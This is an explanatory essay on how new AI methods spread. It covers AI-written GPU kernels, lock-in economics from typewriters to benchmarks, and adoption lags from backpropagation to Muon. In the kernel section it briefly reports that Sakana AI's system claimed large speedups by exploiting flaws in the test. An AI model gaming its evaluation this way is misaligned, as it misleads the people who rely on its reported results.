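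Transformer-only chips could therefore slow new methods, but how much depends on how many developers buy them. M3 and K3 both ran on programmable chips from Nvidia and AMD when their weights came out. Developers who train on chips like these can still try new methods, although a cheap transformer-only chip could make the resulting models unprofitable to serve.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems that write kernels could reduce this slowdown by making unusual operations easier to support, but early results were mixed. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave leading models 250 tasks and found that even the best matched the speed of standard PyTorch code in fewer than 20% of cases. The same year, the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system made some operations 10 to 100 times faster, then admitted that the system had exploited flaws in the test.

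AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, writes programs and improves them by trial and error. It made an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened total training time by only 1%, because the kernel was a small part of the work.

MiniMax reported a much larger improvement when it launched M3. It asked the model to write a kernel that multiplies tables of 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which MiniMax says would typically take an experienced team one to two weeks. M3 received a description of the task, a program to measure speed and an outline that didn't run. It worked for about 24 hours without human help and submitted 147 versions. The kernel's speed rose from 7.6% of the chip's maximum in the first version to 71.3% in the 145th, which was the best. Most other models stopped making progress within 30 submissions.

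The 9.4-fold improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against M3's own first attempt. The 71.3% means more, but multiplying tables is the operation that graphics chips do best and that programmers have written about most. M3 probably learned a lot about it in training, even though MiniMax gave it no finished kernel to copy. On KernelBench Hard, a set of nine kernel problems on a newer Nvidia chip, M3 averaged 28.8% of the maximum speed, according to vLLM's *MiniMax M3*. Memory keeps some operations well below the maximum, so a low average does not necessarily mean the kernels are poor. All the M3 figures come from MiniMax's own tests.

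Writing kernels suits AI systems because a computer can easily check the results. It can compare a kernel's output with that of a slow but correct program and measure how long the kernel takes to run, although the Sakana case shows that the check needs care. Changes to the rest of the serving software are harder to check. For example, an error in prefix caching may appear only when two users' requests overlap in an unusual way.

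Writing kernels faster also leaves the other delays in place. Suppose a new layer needs twelve weeks of work to write six kernels, then ten weeks of changes to the serving software, then sixteen weeks of large training runs to test its quality. If AI writes each kernel in a day, the total falls from 38 weeks to about 27. Sun says the harder problem with MiniMax's first hybrid was weak reasoning that showed up only in a large model. Faster kernels could have lowered the cost of the tests that revealed this weakness, but the team would still have had to train a large model to run them.

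## How researchers' habits, benchmarks and funding keep a method in place

A method that runs well on existing chips may still attract few users, because researchers and companies usually gain by using what others already use. Economists call it lock-in when past adoption makes an established method the better choice for each newcomer, even if they would all be better off with another. They developed the idea with typewriters, cars and railways in mind, but much of it applies to AI.

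### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each person has a preference, but also gains from every earlier user, for example because those users found the faults and wrote the manuals:

*payoff = personal preference + bonus per earlier user × number of earlier users*

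Suppose a newcomer prefers the new method by 10 units, and each earlier user of a method adds 0.1 units to its payoff. She will choose the old method if it has over 100 more users than the new one (10 ÷ 0.1). Then even people who prefer the new method choose the old one, so its lead keeps growing. At a lead of 300 users, she would need an extra incentive worth more than 20 units to choose the new method, and at a lead of 1,000, more than 90.

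Now suppose that half the newcomers prefer one method by 10 units, half prefer the other by as much, and they arrive in random order. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the lead then moves up and down at random. One method will almost certainly get far enough ahead to win, but nobody can tell in advance which. A win takes about 10,000 newcomers on average with a bonus of 0.1, but little more than a hundred with a bonus of 1. So when people gain a lot from sharing a method, they may settle on one before they know much about either.

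Arthur also considered a case in which, unlike in that example, one method is better for everyone. All users have the same tastes, and method B starts badly but improves faster with use. Puffert gives the figures in *Path Dependence*.

| Earlier users of the method | Payoff from method A | Payoff from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who also chooses it, and B never gets a user. Yet if everyone had chosen B, everyone after the first 31 people would have been better off. A young method in machine learning can easily be in B's position, since it competes with one that people have tuned for years.

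The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that somebody who sees B's potential can profit from it. In the table's terms, if nobody uses A yet, a backer who makes up the difference for B's first 20 users will spend 63 units, and after that B will attract users without help. If A already has 100 users, the backer has to spend about 435 units to support 54 people. Either sum may be a good investment for a company that can charge for B later. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies, which is closer to the situation in AI, where rivals can freely copy a published method. For example, Google paid for the research behind the transformer, but its competitors got the design for free.

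### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used to introduce the idea to economists. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys partly to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. Other designs soon removed the problem, and some had a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

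David attributed QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which teachers developed for QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Offices bought the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Retraining people was expensive, while changing a machine's keys was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David thought the result was "the wrong system". He cited a wartime US Navy experiment in which typists switched to a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Their typing speed rose enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

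Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes a Navy study in which typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved by 75%, against 28% for a group given more training on QWERTY. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later researcher, Dvorak himself had run the experiment.

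That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists who switched to a Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group who practised on QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

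Puffert thinks the critics were right about the Navy study but never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY to win. QWERTY may therefore be a good example of lock-in but a poor example of the harm lock-in can do. He considers railways a stronger case. More than half the world's routes use the track width of horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Most engineers have favoured broader tracks, but each new line had to connect with its neighbours.

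### What would count as evidence in AI

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis set a strict standard for harmful lock-in. Someone must have been able to know that another option was better, and there must have been a practicable and worthwhile way to reach it. Under this standard, lock-in isn't harmful just because an early choice still matters or because people now regret it.

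To show that habits, benchmarks or funding keep the transformer in place despite a better alternative, researchers would need a rival method that beats it at large scale when both are tuned equally well. The advantage would have to be big enough to justify the cost of new software and retraining, and the leading developers would have to know this and still not switch. The evidence does not clearly meet these conditions. The transformer beat the LSTM when the MIT group trained both on the same text, and several developers have already replaced most of their full-attention layers with layers that need less computation.

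The long neglect of neural networks comes closer to an avoidable error. In the 2000s, reviewers rejected papers because training the networks was not a convex problem, which had little to do with how well they worked. But there was also too little data for the networks to beat rival methods, so nobody could have shown that they were the better choice. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, then, the neglect was not an avoidable error.

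Lock-in can prevent people from collecting the evidence this standard requires. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is. People who want the best result today keep trying the leading technology, so they keep learning about it and learn almost nothing about the others. In AI, few groups have spent as much on tuning any alternative as the field has spent on transformers. The lack of proof that a better method exists is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

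### The accumulated work of earlier users

In machine learning, the bonus in Arthur's model comes mostly from work that earlier users leave behind. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues note in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that researchers commonly copy the settings and code of successful models, and often start from their trained weights. Most follow-ups to the Vision Transformer, a version of the transformer for images, began with the weights its developers had released. Someone with a different kind of network usually can't load those weights and has to train from scratch.

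Suppose a student has 1,000 hours on a graphics chip. If she tests a small change to a transformer, she can take its settings from earlier papers and spend 900 hours on the experiment. If she tests a new design, she may need 20 trial runs of 40 hours each to find settings that work, which leaves 200 hours for the experiment. The comparison will then be less thorough, even if the new design is better. A company has the same problem with staff, since an engineer who has spent five years fixing failed transformer runs knows much less about why another kind of network fails.

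Shared settings can favor either the established method or the new one. A badly tuned recipe for AdamW made many new optimizers look better than they were, while Google's retest of transformer modifications used fixed settings that may have hidden some good modifications. The remedy in either case is to tune both methods.

Reviewers add to the advantage of the familiar. Dehghani and colleagues write that nearly every researcher eventually receives a review complaining that a paper left out a certain dataset or did not beat the best score on it. Authors learn to choose the expected tests, and more papers with those tests make reviewers expect them even more. A completely new approach does badly under these rules, because at first it has to compete with carefully tuned models. (Economists are not immune. It took six years and 14 rewrites to get Arthur's own working paper on lock-in published,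 because it challenged the orthodoxy of his field, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he wrote it.)

### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

In "The Benchmark Lottery", Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method's rank can depend on which tests happen to be popular. They recalculated the scores of more than 55 models, most of them from Google's study of transformer modifications, for each of the 70 ways to choose four of SuperGLUE's eight language tasks. Six different models came first in at least one selection, and the order of the top three changed with almost every selection.

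They found the same with Long Range Arena, a set of tests for designs that make attention more efficient on long inputs. The design with the best overall score did not come first in any of the five tasks they listed, and was in the top three in only one. On a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking from a single task often differed from the overall ranking, and for some tasks the two were negatively correlated. When scores are averaged, a model that is excellent at one task and poor at another may also rank below one that is mediocre at both.

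These results matter more for refinements than for breakthroughs. Most of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design with similar scores, so small differences could easily change their order. AlexNet led by eleven percentage points, and choosing other tasks would probably not have hidden so large a lead. The greater risk is that researchers overlook a method that would have been much better at something nobody tested.

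GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, may have favored models that use attention. Dehghani and colleagues checked every paper on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them had used GLUE. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, such as a question and a possible answer. Attention suits this well because each word in one text can draw directly on the words in the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that equally sensible tasks of another kind might have encouraged work on convolutional language models, though they don't show that those models would have outperformed those that use attention.

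Several families of methods, including support-vector machines, Bayesian networks and boosting (which combines many simple models), quickly faded from research after deep learning took off around 2014. In work summarised by *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson blame this partly on benchmarks that reward one or two qualities, mainly accuracy. Deep networks reliably gain more accuracy from extra data and compute than other methods do. When researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the top score, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

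Their history could also reflect how well each method performed. Researchers may have dropped support-vector machines because deep networks were much better at recognising images and speech, and companies still use boosting widely for data in tables, where it works well. An earlier study by Koch and three other researchers provides better evidence of narrowing. It found that datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded dataset uses in machine learning papers. But researchers can still try many methods on datasets from a few institutions.

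*Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine learning research, proposes that reviewers judge the idea, using experiments designed to test it, and give less weight to small gains on a leaderboard. This would help methods that at first score below established ones, but it would also make it easier to defend ideas that don't work, which the field adopted shared tests to prevent. Shared tests also once helped to overturn an established method. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA had the money and authority to impose them on the researchers it funded, and this encouraged the move from hand-written rules to machine learning.

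### Whether concentrating on one method is a mistake

Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, argued in a 2025 talk that its success has made another such invention less likely, because the strength of current methods has stifled the freedom that produced them. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, similarly said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said its success led companies to stop publishing their best research and drew nearly everyone to language models. Nobody can check that figure, and both men have companies that would benefit if people believed them.

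Sakana AI (2026) concedes that the popular components work so well that researchers can keep making progress by adjusting them. Suppose a developer can pay for either a refinement with an 80% chance of a 1.2× gain or a new design with a 1% chance of a 10× gain. About 12.6 successive gains of 1.2× equal one 10× gain. Measured in 1.2× gains, the refinement is worth 0.8 on average and the new design about 0.13. The new design is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 6%. If refinements become harder to find and only one in five works, that threshold falls to 1.6%.

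This is a good argument for a single company, but it doesn't show that the whole field divides its effort well. If rivals can copy a new design within months, its inventor receives only part of the benefit and will pay for fewer attempts than would be best for everyone. Many companies making the same calculation will also all choose the same kind of project, even though a hundredth team working on attention probably adds less than a second team working on something neglected.

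Arthur discussed remedies for this in his working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). One was to give early explorers a right to payment from later users. He noted that others could easily avoid a right that covered only a narrow variant, while a right that covered a whole technology would stop them from exploring. Another was for a public body to fund work on promising but unpopular methods. In AI, that body would have to choose methods without knowing which will work, and experts are not good at predicting this.

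### New companies

Private investors have begun to pay for some of this exploration. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company has said very little about its methods, but it raised $1 billion that September and, according to press reports, another $2 billion in April 2025. In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, which combines deep learning with a search for short programs that explain a set of examples. Yann LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to develop JEPA-like models that learn how the world behaves. It had raised just over $1 billion by March 2026, according to press reports.

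In September 2026, Sakana AI announced a Frontier Intelligence Group to give researchers time for speculative ideas without pressure to raise benchmark scores. The company warns that a new approach may look worse after its first step. One of the group's projects trains networks without backpropagation by letting each layer adjust itself from nearby signals. This method had worked poorly in very deep networks, but Sakana AI says its version can train up to 1,000 layers. That removes one obstacle, but to compete with backpropagation, a method also has to learn well from large amounts of data. Even this group also works on improving existing methods, including a project with Nvidia that makes transformers run faster.

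These sums are large for research, but they would pay for only a few tests of a method at full scale. A billion dollars would cover ten training runs at $100 million each, with nothing left for salaries. The money has gone to people already famous for their work on deep learning. A well-known researcher can now raise money for an unusual approach, but a student with a strange idea may find it as hard as before.

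### What breaks a convention

A new method can avoid most of the handicap if people can use it as a drop-in replacement. Suppose the newcomer from the earlier example prefers the new method by 10 units. If the old method leads by 1,000 users, their accumulated work is worth 100 units to her and she won't adopt the new one. If the new method can use 95% of that work, the handicap falls to 5 units and she will. The ReLU spread easily because researchers could change one function and keep the rest of their network. MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3 partly because it could reuse much existing software. But a method that changes everything can reuse very little, so drop-in replacement mainly helps methods that resemble the old one.

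A more radical method has to win by enough to outweigh the handicap, on a test that sceptics already accept. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a lot of stigma, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to embrace it. The benchmarks that now favour deep networks therefore also helped them gain acceptance. After AlexNet's win, deep learning researchers also no longer depended on hostile reviewers, because LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning in 2013. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that year as the first of the new paradigm.

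One large developer can also move first and do the work that thousands of small users would otherwise do. It can write the software, find good settings and train its own staff, as a backer would in Arthur's model. Moonshot did much of this for K3, and other developers of hybrid models can now use the results. Moving first also gives rivals information, which matters because uncertainty can hold back a switch. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that firms with the same preferences and complete information do not get stuck with an inferior standard, but can if each is unsure what the others want.

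The leading AI developers are few and watch one another closely, so they should find it easier to change together than typists and offices did. But they learn much less when the first to switch keeps its method secret. After OpenAI released o1, other companies knew that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, but DeepSeek didn't publish a recipe they could follow until four months later.

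## How long past methods took from paper to wide use

On 12 June 2017, two groups of researchers posted papers containing much of what ChatGPT would need. One paper introduced the transformer. In the other, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The two methods reached the public together in ChatGPT almost five and a half years later, although Google had been using transformers in its search engine since 2019. One more recent method went from invention to wide use in nine months, while backpropagation took nearly four decades.

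### Seven methods and their dates

The dates in the table come from original papers and developers' announcements. Several companies keep their designs secret, so "by" marks the first confirmed date for something that may have happened earlier.

| Method | Invention | Demonstration | Frontier adoption | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1974 | 2011 (speech), 2012 (images) | 2012 | 2012 |
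| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017 | January 2017 | by February 2024 | by January 2025 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | June 2018 | October 2019 |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | September 2020 | January 2022 | November 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | March 2022 | September 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Mamba-type layers in hybrid models | December 2023 | June 2024 | early 2025 | unknown |
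| Muon optimizer | October 2024 | October 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 |

Most of the rows depend on a choice of dates. The one for backpropagation starts in 1974, with Paul Werbos's thesis, and ends in 2012, when Google put deep networks into Android's speech recognition. The year before, Microsoft researchers had shown that a deep network made about a third fewer errors than older methods in transcribing phone calls. But banks had been using Yann LeCun's networks since the 1990s, and by 1998 these were reading several million cheques a day. Counting that as mass use shortens the lag from 38 years to about 24.

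Mixture of experts dates from 1991, but Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the sparse layer for very large networks in January 2017. They placed it between LSTM layers and beat the best published results in language modelling and translation. The press reported in 2023 that GPT-4 used the design, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro used it. DeepSeek's free app brought a mixture-of-experts model to millions of people in January 2025.

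OpenAI demonstrated learning from human feedback in September 2020 by training models to summarise text. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, which was also trained with human feedback, the default in its paid service for programmers.

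A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of its input and adjusts how much of that summary to retain based on each token. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published the design in December 2023. The following June, Nvidia reported that a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers with 8 billion weights beat a matching transformer on all 12 standard tasks tested. The Chinese company Tencent used such a hybrid for its Hunyuan TurboS model in early 2025. If Tencent doesn't count as a leading developer, the first use by one may have been in Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 with related layers. Most leading American developers don't publish their designs, so the date of mass use is unknown.

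For reasoning, the table starts from STaR, a 2022 method similar to the one DeepSeek later used. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers a preview of o1 on the day it announced the model. ChatGPT had about 15.5 million paying subscribers by the end of 2024, according to press estimates collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so the method reached mass use almost immediately after the announcement.

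### Where the time went

These are the lags between the dates:

| Method | Invention to demonstration | Demonstration to frontier adoption | Frontier adoption to mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 37 years | about 1 year | under 1 year |
| Sparse mixture of experts | none | up to 85 months | unknown |
| Transformer | none | 12 months | 16 months |
| Learning from human feedback | 39 months | 16 months | 10 months |
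| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 30 months | none | none |
| Mamba-type layers | 6 months | about 8 months | unknown |
| Muon | none | 9 months | none |

Apart from mixture of experts, the longest waits came before anyone had shown that the method was better. Backpropagation spent 37 of its 38 years in that stage because researchers lacked fast chips, labelled data and interest. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needed a pretrained model that sometimes got the answer right. In 2017 no language model was good enough to be worth correcting with human feedback either, so researchers used about 900 human choices between clips to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

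In six of the seven cases, a leading developer adopted the method within 16 months of its demonstration. The exception is mixture of experts. Even counting from January 2021, when Google researchers reported in *Switch Transformers* that a transformer with experts could train up to seven times as fast as an ordinary one, the first confirmed frontier adoption took 37 months. *Switch Transformers* attributed the slow uptake to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token's data to the right chip and back. If too many tokens need the same expert, its chip is overloaded while others sit idle. The chips also have to hold every expert in memory, although each token uses only a few.

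Muon required much less new engineering. The error signal for a table of weights is itself a table, and any such table can be broken down into separate directions of change, each with a strength:

*M = U S Vᵀ*

*U* and *V* hold the directions and *S* their strengths. In practice a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest, so ordinary training mostly follows those few. Muon replaces *M* with approximately *U Vᵀ*, which gives every direction about the same strength, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become roughly 1. To do this it multiplies tables of numbers together over a few rounds, which graphics chips do well, and this usually adds less than 1% to the calculation.

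The programmer Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed Muon in public. In October 2024 Jordan used it to set a record in an online contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible. A run took less than half an hour on eight graphics chips, so others could cheaply repeat it. In February 2025 Moonshot published a version for larger models. Some weights had grown too large over long runs, so its researchers added a step that steadily shrinks the weights. They also rescaled the adjustments for tables of weights of different shapes, and rewrote the program that divides the work among chips, because Muon needs a whole table at once while AdamW handles each weight separately.

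Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and released it in July 2025. At that scale some attention scores grew out of control, and Moonshot fixed this by shrinking the weights responsible. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, released GLM-4.5 the same month, also trained with Muon. Both companies could serve the finished models with existing software because an optimizer doesn't change a model's design. Muon was nine months old at the time, or about seven years old if one counts Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer based on a similar idea, as its invention.

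Hybrid models show that a method can spread fairly quickly even when it needs a lot of new software. Tencent adopted a hybrid about eight months after Nvidia's test, even though replacing the layers can also change other parts of the design. Kimi K3, for example, dropped the usual explicit signals for word order because its running-summary layers supply that information, according to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026).

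How soon rivals followed seems to have depended mostly on how visible the gain was. OpenAI's o1 was plainly much better at mathematics than earlier models. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1, Google followed at fourteen weeks, and Anthropic at five and a half months. Some had started work before o1 appeared, so these gaps probably understate how long it takes to copy a method from scratch. A visible gain was not enough to make rivals adopt mixture of experts quickly, even though the method came from Google and beat published records in 2017.

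A lack of compute or models therefore explains most of the delay before these methods were demonstrated, and engineering explains the long delay after mixture of experts was demonstrated. But seven cases are too few to separate these causes properly. The newer methods also had far more money and people behind them, which might have shortened their lags regardless of the other causes.

### The transformer from 2017 to ChatGPT

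The transformer first reached the public through a product people already used. Abril (25 October 2019) reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How* that Google was phasing BERT, a transformer-based model, into English-language searches in the United States, a year after Google published BERT and 28 months after the transformer paper.

Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives the example of the search "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Google expected BERT to improve about one in ten US searches in English. Some BERT models were too demanding for its usual hardware, so for the first time it served search results with its latest Cloud TPUs, its own AI chips. Part of the year between BERT's publication and its use in search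 probably went into making it run fast enough.

Researchers elsewhere took longer to switch from recurrent networks such as the LSTM. In 2020, these networks still accounted for 20% of the mentions of specific language models in a sample of conference papers, compared with 41% for BERT, according to *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024). By 2023, the GPT family led with 30%.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, but most people first noticed it through ChatGPT, 65 months later. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that most of that time went into scaling up. Developers now have large computers, so they would not have to wait for them again to scale up a new method.

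OpenAI's main releases show roughly how long the transformer took to reach wide use. The first GPT came out 12 months after the transformer and combined it with next-token pretraining. Over the next 23 months, OpenAI's models grew from 117 million weights to 175 billion in GPT-3. GPT-3.5 finished training 20 months later, in early 2022, and ChatGPT came out about 10 months after that.

Only the 23 months leading up to GPT-3, or 35% of the total, were mainly about scale. Adding the 20 months from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 brings the share to 66%, but OpenAI spent part of that time learning to train models on computer code and human feedback. So Alexander's "most" is right only on a generous count. Researchers also spent some of the scaling period finding out whether scaling worked. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, and many researchers had preferred BERT's approach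 until then. A developer with a new method might have to do similar research even if it had enough chips.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, described the last 10 months in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His team had earlier built WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, and realised that people would want to ask follow-up questions. The team built a chat assistant on GPT-3.5, worked on it for most of 2022, and let friends and family try it. The assistant included browsing, but the team later emphasised this less because the model already contained so much knowledge.

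GPT-4 finished training that August, and early versions tuned to follow instructions impressed people but were unreliable. Schulman says people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team later combined the chat and instruction data to get a model with the strengths of both.

Some of this product work also improved the training. Schulman explains that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task for the people who write and rate examples. They found it much easier to imagine what a helpful robot would say in a conversation, so their data was more consistent and the model behaved more sensibly. The 10 months therefore can't be divided neatly between research and product design.

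OpenAI could probably have released something similar to ChatGPT a little earlier. Schulman thinks another instruction-following model with a chat interface would have come "decently close", though it was worse at knowing its limits. But OpenAI released that model only shortly before ChatGPT, so his remark doesn't show that OpenAI could have avoided the whole 10-month gap. InstructGPT, which used much the same method, had been available since January 2022, but OpenAI had not promoted it to the public, according to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Google had also built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman remembers as better suited to entertainment than to practical work.

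Schulman made a much stronger claim in a later interview, summarised in TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He says that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. His example is nanoGPT, a small program that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. It shows how little code a language model needs, but it reproduces something like GPT-2, which is far weaker than GPT-3.5. Schulman's own history is better evidence that conviction about language models was scarce. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not fully persuaded him, and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3.

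### Algorithms and datasets

In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist and inventor Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six well-known AI breakthroughs and compared how long after its algorithm and how long after its dataset each one appeared.

| Result | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
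| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of good datasets had been the limiting factor in AI breakthroughs, and that many of the algorithms behind future ones might already be published.

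The list is hand-picked, and he had to choose which part of each system to date. He describes most of the algorithms as "variants" of older ones, but the changes were often important. For example, DeepMind's Atari player combined a 1992 learning rule with a deep network and a way of replaying past experience, a combination DeepMind first described in 2013. Counting from 2013 gives a gap of two years, the same as for the dataset. Deep Blue also relied heavily on special chips that searched about 200 million positions a second, which neither column includes.

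The gaps for data may also be short because people often collect a dataset when they are about to attempt the problem, as Google did for translation and IBM for Watson. The data will then be newer than the algorithm even if the obstacle was compute. To show that data was the obstacle, one would also need to look at good datasets that led to no advance.

Wissner-Gross predicted that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works or pass standard human exams within a few years, given the right data. Machines have since done both, but they relied on the transformer, which Google published a year after his essay. In this section's table, the transformer, mixture of experts and Muon each beat an established method as soon as their inventors published them, and none needed a new dataset first.

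### Failures and recent methods

The table of adoption dates also has a selection problem, because it includes only methods that developers adopted. Capsule networks appeared in 2017, the same year as the transformer, and in the nine years since, no leading developer has built its main model with them. The averages leave out that wait, along with the waits of many less famous methods. The table can therefore give a rough idea of how long a successful method takes to reach wide use, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a new method will succeed.

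The shorter lags near the bottom of the table may also be misleading. Muon was 26 months old in December 2026, so its recorded lag could not have been longer than that. Suppose that half of all successful methods take one year to reach wide use and half take eight, regardless of when they were invented. The average lag for those invented in 2010 is 4.5 years. Of those invented in 2023, only the fast half have reached wide use by the end of 2026, so the average lag among them is one year. Adoption seems more than four times as fast for the 2023 methods, even though the mix of fast and slow methods is the same in both years.

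A fairer comparison would include every promising method published in a given year and measure the share that developers had adopted after, say, three years. That would count the methods that failed or spread slowly. But someone would have to judge, without hindsight, which methods had looked promising at the time.

### The slower spread among users

Users generally take much longer to reorganise their work around a technology than developers take to build it. The economist Paul David gave the classic example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity also rose sharply.

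Early adopters of electric power often just replaced a steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could be stopped without stopping the others. But owners of old factories that still worked had little reason to rebuild them.

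Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something similar for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of methods, product development, adoption and wider diffusion as separate stages. They argue that adoption and diffusion depend on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, which usually takes decades. Counting users can make adoption look further along than it is. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but because most used it rarely, their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

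In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks roughly estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and a technology takes over 50 years to reshape the economy. His example of software spreading slowly is the Unix family of operating systems. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, its free relative Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012.

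ChatGPT has spread much faster than that. Its weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI figures listed by IT之家. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in December that more than 100 million people were paying. But it is much easier for one person to open a free website than for a company to reorganise its work.

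Firms have been slower. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses with employees about their use of AI every two weeks. The share using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the bureau's figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%, but the bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

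An earlier wording change had a much larger effect. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% by February 2026. Willison warns that the two series are not comparable. With the broader question, the share among these firms had reached about 40% by October.

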